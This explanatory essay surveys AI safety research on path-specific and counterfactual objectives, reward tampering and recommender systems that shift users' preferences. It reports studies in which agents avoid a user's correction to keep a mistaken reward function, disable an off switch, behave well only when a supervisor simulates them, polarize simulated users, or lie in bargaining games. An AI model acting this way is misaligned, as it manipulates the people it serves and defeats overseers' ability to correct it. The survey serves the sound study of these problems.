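# Path-specific and counterfactual objectives: optimizing long-term outcomes while ignoring influence on human preferences

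## Why long-horizon agents gain from changing what people want

Path-specific and counterfactual objectives are training goals for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that deal with people over long periods. They reward a system for outcomes many steps ahead, but not for effects that come from changes in what people want or in the rule that scores the system. The proposals come from AI safety, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Many took recommender systems, which pick the next post, video or article for a user, as their test case.

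In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the problem that path-specific and counterfactual objectives address. A system that maximizes people's future satisfaction can raise its score by giving them more of what they want or by making them easier to please, and the score alone does not show which it did.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, starts in some state of the world and takes an action. The world moves to a new state, the agent receives a number called the reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward function, which produces this number, can be code that counts clicks, a trained model that imitates human judgement, or a person who gives ratings. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking an action in each state, to raise the total reward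 over a sequence of steps.

The horizon is the number of steps of reward that training counts when evaluating an action. An objective with a horizon of one step is myopic. For example, suppose a news app earns a point per click. Under a myopic objective, it shows the headline the reader is most likely to click now. With a horizon of thirty steps, it can earn more points by first showing a headline the reader is less likely to click, if that makes the next twenty-nine clicks more likely.

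Textbook reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function, but how people rate things changes over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead assign a separate reward function to each "cognitive state" a person can be in. A cognitive state includes everything that affects the person's ratings, including preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. A preference shift is any change in what a person wants or how they rate outcomes, whether or not the system caused it.

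If a person's ratings can change over time, someone has to decide which ratings count. One natural choice is to rate each step by the person's preferences at that step, then add up the ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

### Two arrows

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes represent the agent's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, and whose arrows represent causal influence. In the simplest diagram of a recommender rewarded for clicks, arrows run from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, from those opinions to clicks, and directly from the choice of posts to clicks.

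*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. An agent has a control incentive on a variable X, such as the user's opinions, if it could score differently were it able to set X separately from its action. Formally, for every optimal policy, there must be some other action that would change the expected reward if it affected the reward only through X, with everything else as it would be under the actual decision. For the recommender, this means asking how many clicks the ordinary post would draw from a user whose opinions another post had already changed.

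The definition is fiddly to apply, but Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward, which is much simpler to check. The path is necessary because the imagined action cannot change X unless a path leads from the decision to X, and changing X cannot affect the score unless a path leads from X to the reward. It is sufficient because, for any diagram with such a path, one can choose numbers that make the incentive appear. The test therefore identifies where an incentive is possible but doesn't measure its strength. The proof covers only diagrams with a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

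In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) drew the diagram for many steps. A recommendation affects the user's hidden interests at the next step, those interests affect what the user clicks after that, and the clicks contribute to the reward. The reward rule stays at one point per click while the user's interests change.

The problem requires a causal path with two arrows, one from the agent's action to a person's preferences and one from those preferences to reward. Removing either arrow breaks the path. A designer can do little about the first, because a recommender has to show people something, and whatever they read or watch may alter their interests. The designer has more control over the second because the designer chooses what to reward.

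Cutting the arrow still creates a problem for learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender also learns from its record of past clicks, and that without any such record reinforcement learning cannot connect a recommendation with its results. A designer who cuts the arrow has to find a substitute for the user's actual reactions.

The test misses influence that occurs as a by-product, and this gap affects everything built on the test. Suppose the designer has cut the second arrow, but the agent's best policy still happens to change people's opinions. The test finds no control incentive, because the change earns the agent no reward. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes accidental changes. They say a system influences a person whenever the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing, and that there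 is an incentive for influence when every optimal policy has that effect.

### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a man named Bob. At each step, the system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Bob rates exposure at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. An example in the paper's appendix with the same mathematical structure gives the ratings for doing nothing, which are +10 in the natural state and −100 in the changed one.

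Bob starts in his natural state, and the objective is real-time reward. With a horizon of one step, leaving him alone earns 10 and exposing him earns −100, so the system leaves him alone. With two steps, it still leaves him alone, because that earns 20, while exposing him twice earns −100 and then +100, for a total of 0. With three steps, exposing him each time earns 100 in total and leaving him alone earns only 30, so the system exposes him.

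| Horizon | Do nothing at every step | Influence at every step | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | Influence |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | Influence |

Mixed sequences score lower than the better column at every horizon shown. Doing nothing earns 10 points per step, while influence earns 100 per step minus a fixed 200. Influence therefore scores higher at horizons of three steps or more, and its lead grows by 90 points with each additional step.

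One can object that if these numbers are right, the system should convert Bob, since he has one bad step and is delighted ever after. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument adds up ratings from two different versions of a person as though both used the same scale, an assumption that philosophers and economists dispute. Letting Bob anticipate the conversion doesn't solve the problem. Natural Bob could raise his penalty in proportion to the horizon, so that conversion never increases the total rating, but converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and this could continue indefinitely.

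I think the reply gets its best support from another small example in the same appendix... 

one in which both versions of the person agree. The original person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. The changed person rates doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. Each prefers, by the same margin, that the system leave them alone. Yet over three steps doing nothing earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0, 20 and 25, or 45 in all. The changed person simply gives higher marks for everything, and an agent that maximizes the sum of marks has reason to produce that person against the wishes of both.

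In a companion to Bob's example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to go and work out. She resents the nudge now (−100) but values it once she has energy (+100). The ratings are the same as Bob's, but most people will feel differently about the two cases. A formula that uses only the ratings and how they change therefore cannot allow the trainer's nudge and rule out the conspiracy feed.

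Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about long horizons. It applies to deterministic environments with finitely many states, where a person has one of two possible reward functions. The person starts with the first, and in some state the agent can reach, a particular action permanently switches them to the second. If some policy can earn a long-run average of real-time reward per step after the switch that is higher, by a fixed margin, however small, than the best the agent can earn without ever switching, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

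The proof works because the agent takes the loss from the switch only once but gains the margin at every later step, which eventually makes up for any finite loss. The horizon needed depends on the case. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

### What a short horizon misses

Keeping every system myopic would prevent some manipulation, but it is not a complete remedy. An agent cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten steps if training never scores more than five. Even a manipulation it can carry out may lose the agent more reward than it gains before the horizon ends, as with Bob at two steps.

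But some influence raises reward immediately and lowers it later. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. A misleading headline gets more reward than honest news when it appears, but it disillusions the user, so later recommendations get less. A myopic recommender shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, because the later drop in reward falls outside its horizon. If the recommender optimizes over two steps, the best policy is to show news first and clickbait second, when there is no later reward to lose. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

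As the horizon lengthens, influence can also become the best policy and then stop being the best. In another of the paper's worked cases, influence takes two steps and loses 10 points on each, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. After those two steps, influence earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, falling by one each step. With a horizon of one step, the agent cannot complete the influence. From two to five steps it can, but it scores less than if it had left the person alone. Influence is the best policy from six to fifteen steps, but not from sixteen on. In another case, the best policy changes with every added step. A designer who shortens or lengthens the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another. For instance, lengthening it to prevent clickbait could make it worthwhile to build addictive habits in users.

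A myopic agent is also much less useful. Teaching someone a difficult concept takes many steps, and the student may not enjoy the early ones. A tutor that scores each exchange by the student's immediate satisfaction has an incentive to give the answer. The purpose of teaching and therapy is to change the person, so a system that cannot plan such a change cannot do either.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train today's chatbots largely on people's reactions to single replies, which give little information about whether months of use weaken a person's skills, friendships or judgement. The perspective paper reports no new experiment, but it draws on, among other studies, a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise.

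Denton and colleagues want longer horizons, but they are careful about what goes into the reward. They note that recommender platforms have already moved from clicks to "long-term value", which they mostly measure by whether users keep coming back. Optimizing for retention can leave addiction and echo chambers unchanged or make them worse, so a longer horizon with the same sort of reward would repeat the problem in Bob's case.

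### Evidence that systems learn to influence users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find the strategy on its own. Their simulated recommender had thirty turns with each user, and on each turn it could offer an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user had a probability of clicking on each type of article. The "strong left" user, for example, began at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. Drawing on studies of social media, they made users more likely to click on articles from their own side after the recommender offered them one from the opposing side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

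The recommender was trained on five types of user with plain Q-learning, an older algorithm that provably converges on the best policy for this kind of problem. With left-leaning users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed how the user leaned. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to a user who had by then moved further left. With right-leaning users it followed the same pattern, with left and right swapped. It had nothing to gain from shifting centrists, so it showed them what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four types of user not included in the training.

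The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use a polarizing effect if one exists. It cannot show that real platforms polarize people, because the effect was built into the simulation. A cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar total reward. Manipulation therefore brought little extra reward in this setting, yet repeated training runs converged on it.

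The evidence for language models is more recent and less direct. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings, and people rate a reply after they have read it. Carroll and colleagues observe that the reply can therefore influence the person rating it, through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts. The influence and the reward it earns then occur within a single step, so a myopic objective does not separate them. One would expect this to produce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

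Ratings strongly affect what models learn. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how developers retrain many models on successive batches of user feedback, and shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information in its replies. Models can also influence users. Denton and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which sycophantic replies made people less ready to see their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Training on ratings does not reliably remove the problem. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites earlier work in which deception persisted after training with human feedback.

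Incentives also affect models' behavior during use, at least in some tasks. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios. In one task, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens according to how highly each claimed to value them, with a penalty for overstating. The size of the penalty affected the rate of lying about twice as much as the next strongest factor, how the instructions framed honesty. In debates, sales talks and committee work, however, task difficulty had the largest effect. A model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another (average correlation 0.055).

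These incentives were written into the prompt, and the other party in the bargaining game was a model. None of the language-model studies covered here trains a system over a long horizon on real people and then measures how their preferences changed. The claim that chatbots will learn what the simulated recommender learned is therefore still supported only by the theory and by evidence for its separate parts.

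### The third option

Designers face a dilemma. An agent that maximizes real-time reward over a long horizon gains from changing people whenever the changed person is easier to satisfy. Shortening the horizon means giving up teaching and planning, and it still leaves room for clickbait and flattery.

The third option keeps the long horizon but removes the causal link from preferences to reward. The agent plans as far ahead as its task requires, but increases in its score caused by changes in someone's preferences do not count. Some proposals score the future with a reward function fixed in advance, or with the preferences a person would have had without the system. Path-specific objectives do this more directly, by subtracting the part of an action's effect that passes through the person's preferences.

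The diagrams don't settle whether this avoids both short-sightedness and manipulation. An agent with nothing to gain from changing people may still change them for the worse by accident. An objective that ignores every change of mind also ignores good ones, such as a pupil's growing interest in a subject or a patient's recovery, which may be the reason for building the system.

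## Current-reward-function optimization

The third option originated in work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent can plan any distance ahead, but it scores every predicted state with the reward function it has when it chooses. A later change to the reward function therefore does not raise the current plan's score.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give the fullest analysis of current-reward-function optimization in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the reward function as a part of the world that the agent might be able to influence. The reward function may be a program on a nearby computer, or a model that developers keep training on people's feedback.

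### One changed subscript

Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that step. R(Sₜ; Θₜ) is the reward those settings give to that state. An agent choosing at step k, in an episode that ends at step m, normally maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

Under current-reward-function optimization it maximizes the expected value of

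R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The agent can raise the first sum by bringing about better states or by altering the settings. It can raise the second only by bringing about better states, because Θₖ is already fixed when the agent chooses.

A current-reward-function agent has to predict future states and evaluate them with its present reward function, so it needs a model of the world and a reward function that it can apply to states that have not occurred. An ordinary agent can instead learn to predict its future rewards directly, without modeling how they are produced.

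The change removes the incentive to influence Bob in the conspiracy example. If natural Bob's ratings score all three steps, exposing him each time earns −300 and leaving him alone earns 30. Each further step widens the gap by 110 points, so a longer horizon no longer favors influence.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the method as scoring with "the current or initial reward function". If someone corrects a mistake in the reward function, an agent that uses the current function changes course at its next decision, while an agent that always uses the initial one never responds to the correction, which is a form of lock-in.

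### From self-rewriting programs to reward tampering

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. Before each rewrite, it must prove that the change yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. Utility is expected future success, as defined by a formula inside the program. Everitt and colleagues suggest that he may have been the first to encounter the tampering problem, since the program could also rewrite this formula. His answer was to evaluate any rewrite of the formula using the current formula.

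The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the same reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) to predict that advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One of these is a tendency to protect their goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) put the argument in mathematical form and proved that an agent will not modify itself if it does so only for a strict gain as measured by its current utility function.

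That proof did not cover changes that make no difference to the score. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) covers them and also shows how easily a designer can miss the safe case. Its example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns the maximum score for everything.

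An agent that scores future outcomes with whatever reward function it has at the time gains by typing the command, after which its chess no longer affects its score. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees how the command would change its play has reason not to type it, because it would then win fewer games. An agent that uses its current reward function but does not foresee the change in its play is indifferent, because both options look equally good to it.

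The 2016 paper proves that every optimal policy for the agent with foresight makes only harmless changes to itself, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The guarantee covers the actions the agent actually takes and assumes that the agent knows the consequences of each self-modification. The agent might still cheat by altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

### Time inconsistency

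An agent that always optimizes its current reward function may change its objective from one step to the next. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that spends several steps moving rocks into a goal area and then, after an update that favors diamonds, spends several more moving the rocks out. This behavior is called time-inconsistent. A planner can account for this inconsistency or ignore it.

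A considering agent predicts that its later self will pursue whatever reward function is in force at that time. It therefore plans backwards, first working out what it would do at the last step for each possible state and reward function. It uses those answers to work out what it would do at the step before, and so on back to the present.

An ignoring agent plans as if it will carry out the whole plan under its current reward function. It need not predict later reward functions, which makes the algorithm simpler.

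The considering agent has reason to protect its reward function, because changing it would make the agent pursue a different objective later. Fixing Θₖ removes the arrow in the causal diagram from later reward functions to the agent's score, so the change has no direct effect on the score. An indirect path remains, in which the present action affects the next reward function, which affects the agent's next action, which affects a later state, which the present function scores. The ignoring agent's plan has no such path, because in that plan later actions do not depend on later reward functions.

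Everitt and colleagues conclude from the diagrams, under assumptions examined below, that a considering agent's only possible incentive concerning the reward function is to preserve it, while an ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it. Preserving the function in this sense allows some changes, because a new function does no harm if every policy that is best under it is also best under the old one.

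Protecting the reward function helps against accidents but is a problem when the function is wrong. The 2016 paper lists the drawbacks. A considering agent will resist designers who want to correct its objective. If the objective is meant to improve as the agent learns, the agent has reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also drop the exploration its designers built in, since exploring usually lowers the expected score.

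The ignoring agent accepts corrections, but it also doesn't protect itself from damage. It might even damage its own circuits, since its planning gives it no reason to avoid that. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend neither approach in general. The choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want diamonds there. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object in the area earns or loses a point per step. The settings start out reversed, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them.

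The agent can change the settings in two ways. Stepping on a setting's tile flips it between +1 and −1. Stepping on the user's tile sets both settings to their intended values, which represents a person noticing the mistake and correcting it.

The standard agent sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it earns 2 points per step. The faulty and corrected settings would both give 0, because the two objects' values cancel.

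The considering agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the setting tiles, thereby preserving its mistaken reward function. If it passed the user, it would later bring in diamonds and clear out rocks, and its current reward function counts both as losses.

The ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks, but it has no reason to walk around the user, so it receives the correction on the way. From the next decision on, it scores states with the corrected function, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. It leaves the setting tiles alone because flipping them would not make any state score higher under its current reward function.

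The ignoring agent's success depends partly on the layout. It is indifferent to correction and doesn't seek it, so it would keep gathering rocks if the user stood a few squares off its route. If a setting tile lay on its shortest path, it would step on the tile. An agent that instead scores outcomes by the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a harmless fixed policy can plan for the correction in advance.

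*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests the idea in practice. In its version of the game, the reward starts out correct, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10 points. When the program receives an unexpected reward, it trains two copies of itself for a while, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both policies with its current estimate of reward and keeps the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

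Experience in which rocks are valuable leads to a policy of gathering rocks. The current estimate scores that policy poorly, so the program discards the experience. In this game and six other simulated tasks, the program performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faults.

The program forecasts how learning will change its own behavior, so it is a considering agent and has the same drawback as the others. If the designers really changed their minds about rocks, the program would receive the same surprising rewards and could reject them for the same reason. It also needs starting data free of exploits so that its first estimate of reward is sound. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor first estimate can entrench bad preferences.

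### How the learning algorithm can decide

A designer may get one treatment or the other without choosing it. Q-learning and SARSA, two textbook algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step both revise the estimate toward the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′. They differ in how they value that next state:

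- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available there, whatever the agent does next.
- SARSA uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Interference with the agent's next action affects SARSA's estimate but not Q-learning's.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the interruptions count as part of the task, the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, given enough exploration, ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, and that SARSA does not. SARSA gains this property with a small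 change to its update, which replaces the action forced by the interruption with one drawn from SARSA's own policy.

SARSA learns the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning can learn the value of a different policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this textbook distinction does not determine whether an algorithm ignores interference. "Virtual" SARSA, which samples the next action from its own policy as the repaired version does, ignores interference like Q-learning. "Empirical" SARSA, which uses the action that actually occurred, accounts for future interference.

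The experiments used two gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward and then makes the agent's later moves partly random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA disabled the switch and avoided the whisky, as did an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward, regardless of how it does so.

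Each algorithm got one game right and the other wrong, for the same reason. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the designer decide which changes to treat as part of the environment. If the learner records the move it intended and treats the drunken stumble as part of the environment, Q-learning avoids the whisky as well. Someone still has to sort the changes into legitimate and harmful ones beforehand, and the algorithm does not help with that.

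In a third environment, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in simulation and cut the real task short if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. The reward-maximizing evolution strategy found a policy that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor consistently caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable because it exposes the faulty reward to the supervisor.

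These experiments concern interference with actions, so they apply to changes in the reward function only by analogy. Everitt and colleagues draw the analogy cautiously, saying that some forms of SARSA may naturally consider such changes and Q-learning may naturally ignore them. Q-learning also does not supply the other half of the method, because it learns from rewards as they arrive and will learn to tamper if tampering raises them. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained to polarize its users was a Q-learner, and so was the ordinary learner that flipped the switch in the 2026 version of rocks and diamonds.

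### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues' conclusions depend on the assumptions that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. The researchers make these assumptions by leaving certain arrows out of their diagrams.

A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can read it, the agent may gain by rewriting it to convince them that it will cooperate, because their cooperation leads to states that score higher under its current reward function. The guarantee then fails for both considering and ignoring agents.

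A reward function is uninformative if it does not help to predict what will happen in the world. Everitt and colleagues note that if the reward function is informative, a considering agent may modify it because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. For example, the agent might flip a setting to find out whether anyone is watching. An ignoring agent does not need the reward function to be uninformative, provided that it plans as if it will never observe the later reward functions.

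Both kinds of agent also need the reward function to be state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the reward function itself. A well-meaning designer could easily violate this assumption. For example, to make an agent welcome correction, the designer might add a point for every update the user makes to the reward function. The agent would then have reason to provoke updates, perhaps by making mistakes on purpose. A penalty for every update would give it reason to prevent them.

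### From code to a person's mind

Current-reward-function optimization changes nothing for a recommender that is rewarded one point per click. The two sums are identical because only the user's interests change, and those are part of the state. For the method to protect the user's preferences at all, the designer has to treat the user's own way of rating things as the reward function Θₜ and score future states by the ratings the user would give now.

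Fixing the ratings worked in Bob's case because his opinions affected only his ratings. Real people's opinions also affect what they do. Suppose an agent scores the future by a user's current wish for a clean river. If it turns her into a zealot, she will campaign, and the campaign may clean the river. The agent then scores well under her current ratings, even though it cleaned the river by changing her. Fixing the ratings removes the direct causal path from her later preferences to the score but leaves the path through her behavior.

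Some influence along the same path is welcome. A pupil who now wants to pass an exam will study more if the tutor makes the subject interesting, so a tutor scored by the pupil's current wish still has reason to do so. The objective does not distinguish this influence from the kind that turns someone into a zealot.

Changes in people's preferences can also be informative. A patient who comes to dislike a medicine may have noticed a side effect that no one has measured. A considering agent could therefore gain by unsettling people's preferences to see how they respond. An ignoring agent avoids that incentive only by planning as though it will never learn what the patient comes to think. It will adapt once the patient objects, but it cannot plan a cautious first dose on the grounds that she may soon form an opinion.

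Human preferences are also not purely state-based, since people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. His present ratings then favor a future without the craving, which gives the agent a direct incentive to change what he wants. Most people would call that help. But to act on his wish, the agent would have to count a change in his preferences toward its objective, which the third option was meant to rule out.

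Both treatments of time inconsistency also look worse when the reward function is a person. A considering agent that preserves its reward function would keep someone from changing their mind, for example by steering them away from news or friends that might persuade them. An ignoring agent has no reason to do this, but its indifference is a bigger problem than it was on the board, where it could reach the goal without touching a setting tile. A recommender has no equivalent route, because any post may shift the reader's interests a little.

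The agent optimizes for the reader's current preferences, even if its own posts have changed them. If its posts happen to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his current ratings will reflect his new beliefs, and from the next step on the agent has an incentive to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

An agent can also leave a person's preferences alone and deceive them about the facts. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the input to the reward function. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to have arrived without moving. A person who rates outcomes by what they see can be deceived in the same way, even if the way they rate outcomes is held fixed.

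Finally, the agent has to be able to apply the reward function to imagined states. It can do this directly if the reward function is a program, but if the reward comes from a person's judgment, it needs a model of that person. Opryshko and colleagues tried something similar on their simulated tasks by removing the check on new experience and training the agent on a reward model frozen after its initial training. The agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks and failed where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its real performance collapsed.

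## Rewarding a recommender on a model of the user's original opinions

Current-reward-function optimization doesn't help with a recommender that earns a point per click. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions would come from a separately trained model of the user's opinions as they were before the system acted. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, had already sketched this design.

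### Predicted clicks instead of real ones

In the ordinary diagram, the choice of posts affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. In the redesigned diagram, the reward is the number of predicted clicks, and the only arrows into it come from the choice of posts and the model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward, so by the path test, there is no control incentive on those opinions. The system can't gain by altering the model either, because the developers finished it before the system chose anything.

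The objective still rewards the direct effect of posts on clicks, so the system has an incentive to show posts that people want. It scores well on posts the original user would have clicked and badly on posts they would have ignored.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021), a critique of the design, gives a small example. The system picks five posts and shows them one at a time, and the user leaves the site at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking a panda post, but reading one panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later one.

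| Five posts about | Expected real clicks | Expected clicks under the original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An agent rewarded for real clicks shows pandas, because 40% of users will click all five panda posts. The redesigned agent is rewarded according to users' original opinions, under which each panda post has only a 40% chance of a click, so it shows cats. The calculation doesn't distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones, so the agent would also pass over the panda posts if they were instead an introduction to chess.

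The agent can still change the user's opinions as a by-product. The same comment points out that if every available post changes opinions, this will happen whichever post the agent chooses.

The design protects only what the designer has classed as an opinion. Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that picks opponents for a new player to sell her a sword. She initially knows that a plain longsword is as good as a flashy, more expensive one. If she loses to a stronger player with the flashy sword, she wrongly blames the sword for her defeat and buys one. A system scored on her original ranking of the swords gains nothing from arranging this loss, because by that ranking she would buy the cheaper sword whoever beat her.

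But the match also teaches her about the game, and the score still counts that knowledge. Armstrong and Gorman argue that when the knowledge and the ranking are correlated, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking. Suppose she comes away believing that strong players carry flashy swords. If the designer has classed this belief as knowledge, predicted sales go up and the agent is again rewarded for choosing the flashy opponent. Carey and colleagues had already warned more generally that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who proposed the design said they had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to distinguish it from influence as a side effect.

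### Where the model comes from

The design works only if the model predicts whether the user would click given their original opinions. A model can easily learn how earlier posts affect later clicks instead, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the site offered it on its own.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues (2022) showed that you can't tell from the diagram whether the developers have done this. Their paper defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. To test for this, they add a "mechanism" node for each variable in a diagram, which represents the rule that produces the variable.

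One of their examples is a mouse that can go left or right for cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time. If someone changes this to 10% and the mouse has time to learn, it starts going left. The mouse's decision rule depends on the rule for placing the cheese, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's mechanism. A thermostat would carry on as before if someone turned its heater into a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a recommender that stops learning on release is an agent when taken together with its training process, if that process would have produced a different policy had the recommender's actions had different effects.

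The recommender has three relevant mechanisms: how people's opinions respond to posts, how the score calculates predicted clicks from a post and a user model, and the recommender's policy. We get Kenton and colleagues' graph by changing one mechanism at a time and redoing everything that depends on it.

1. Change the scoring rule and train again. The policy comes out different, because training maximizes that score. An arrow therefore runs from the scoring rule to the policy.
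2. Change how people's opinions respond to posts. If the developers fitted the scoring rule to records of past users, those users would have clicked on different things, and the fitted rule would come out different. An arrow therefore runs from people's responses to the scoring rule.
3. Join the two arrows. A path now runs from people's responses, through the scoring rule, to the policy. The trained system adapts to how its posts can influence people, and Kenton and colleagues read this as goal-directed influence.

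The original diagram omits the path because it starts when the recommender chooses its posts. By then, the influence has already affected the score through the data.

In the panda example, suppose the developers fit the model to an older recommender's records, and half of the panda posts in those records went to people whom an earlier panda post had already won over. Those people clicked every time and the others clicked 40% of the time, so the model estimates a 70% chance of a click on a panda post. This is higher than the 50% for cats, so the new recommender shows pandas to everyone. If panda posts had never changed anyone's mind, the model would have estimated 40% and the recommender would have shown cats.

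The new recommender gains nothing from converting any particular user, since its score is the same whether or not the user converts. This limits the harm if the model's only inputs are the post and the user's original opinions, because such a model cannot reward a post for its effect on later clicks. The limit disappears if the model also takes the user's recent reading as an input. In the model's data, people who have just read about pandas click on pandas, so an agent that uses it to plan five posts ahead will open with a panda, just as it would if it counted real clicks.

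So whether the design works depends on how the developers obtain the model. Carey and colleagues suggest two ways. The better one is to show each user in the training data a single post, so that no other post from the system can have affected the click. The post's own headline can still influence the reader in the moment before they click, but otherwise the arrow from people's responses to the scoring rule disappears. However, according to the comment with the panda example, one post per user leaves so little data to learn from that recommendations may become much worse.

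Carey and colleagues also suggest a model that assumes posts don't affect one another. The assumption doesn't remove the arrow if the data come from people who saw many posts, and such a model would learn the 70% in the example. Pooling the clicks of similar users has the same problem. Real recommenders need to pool because one person's clicks reveal little about their opinions, but pooled records don't separate the opinions people brought to the site from those they picked up there.

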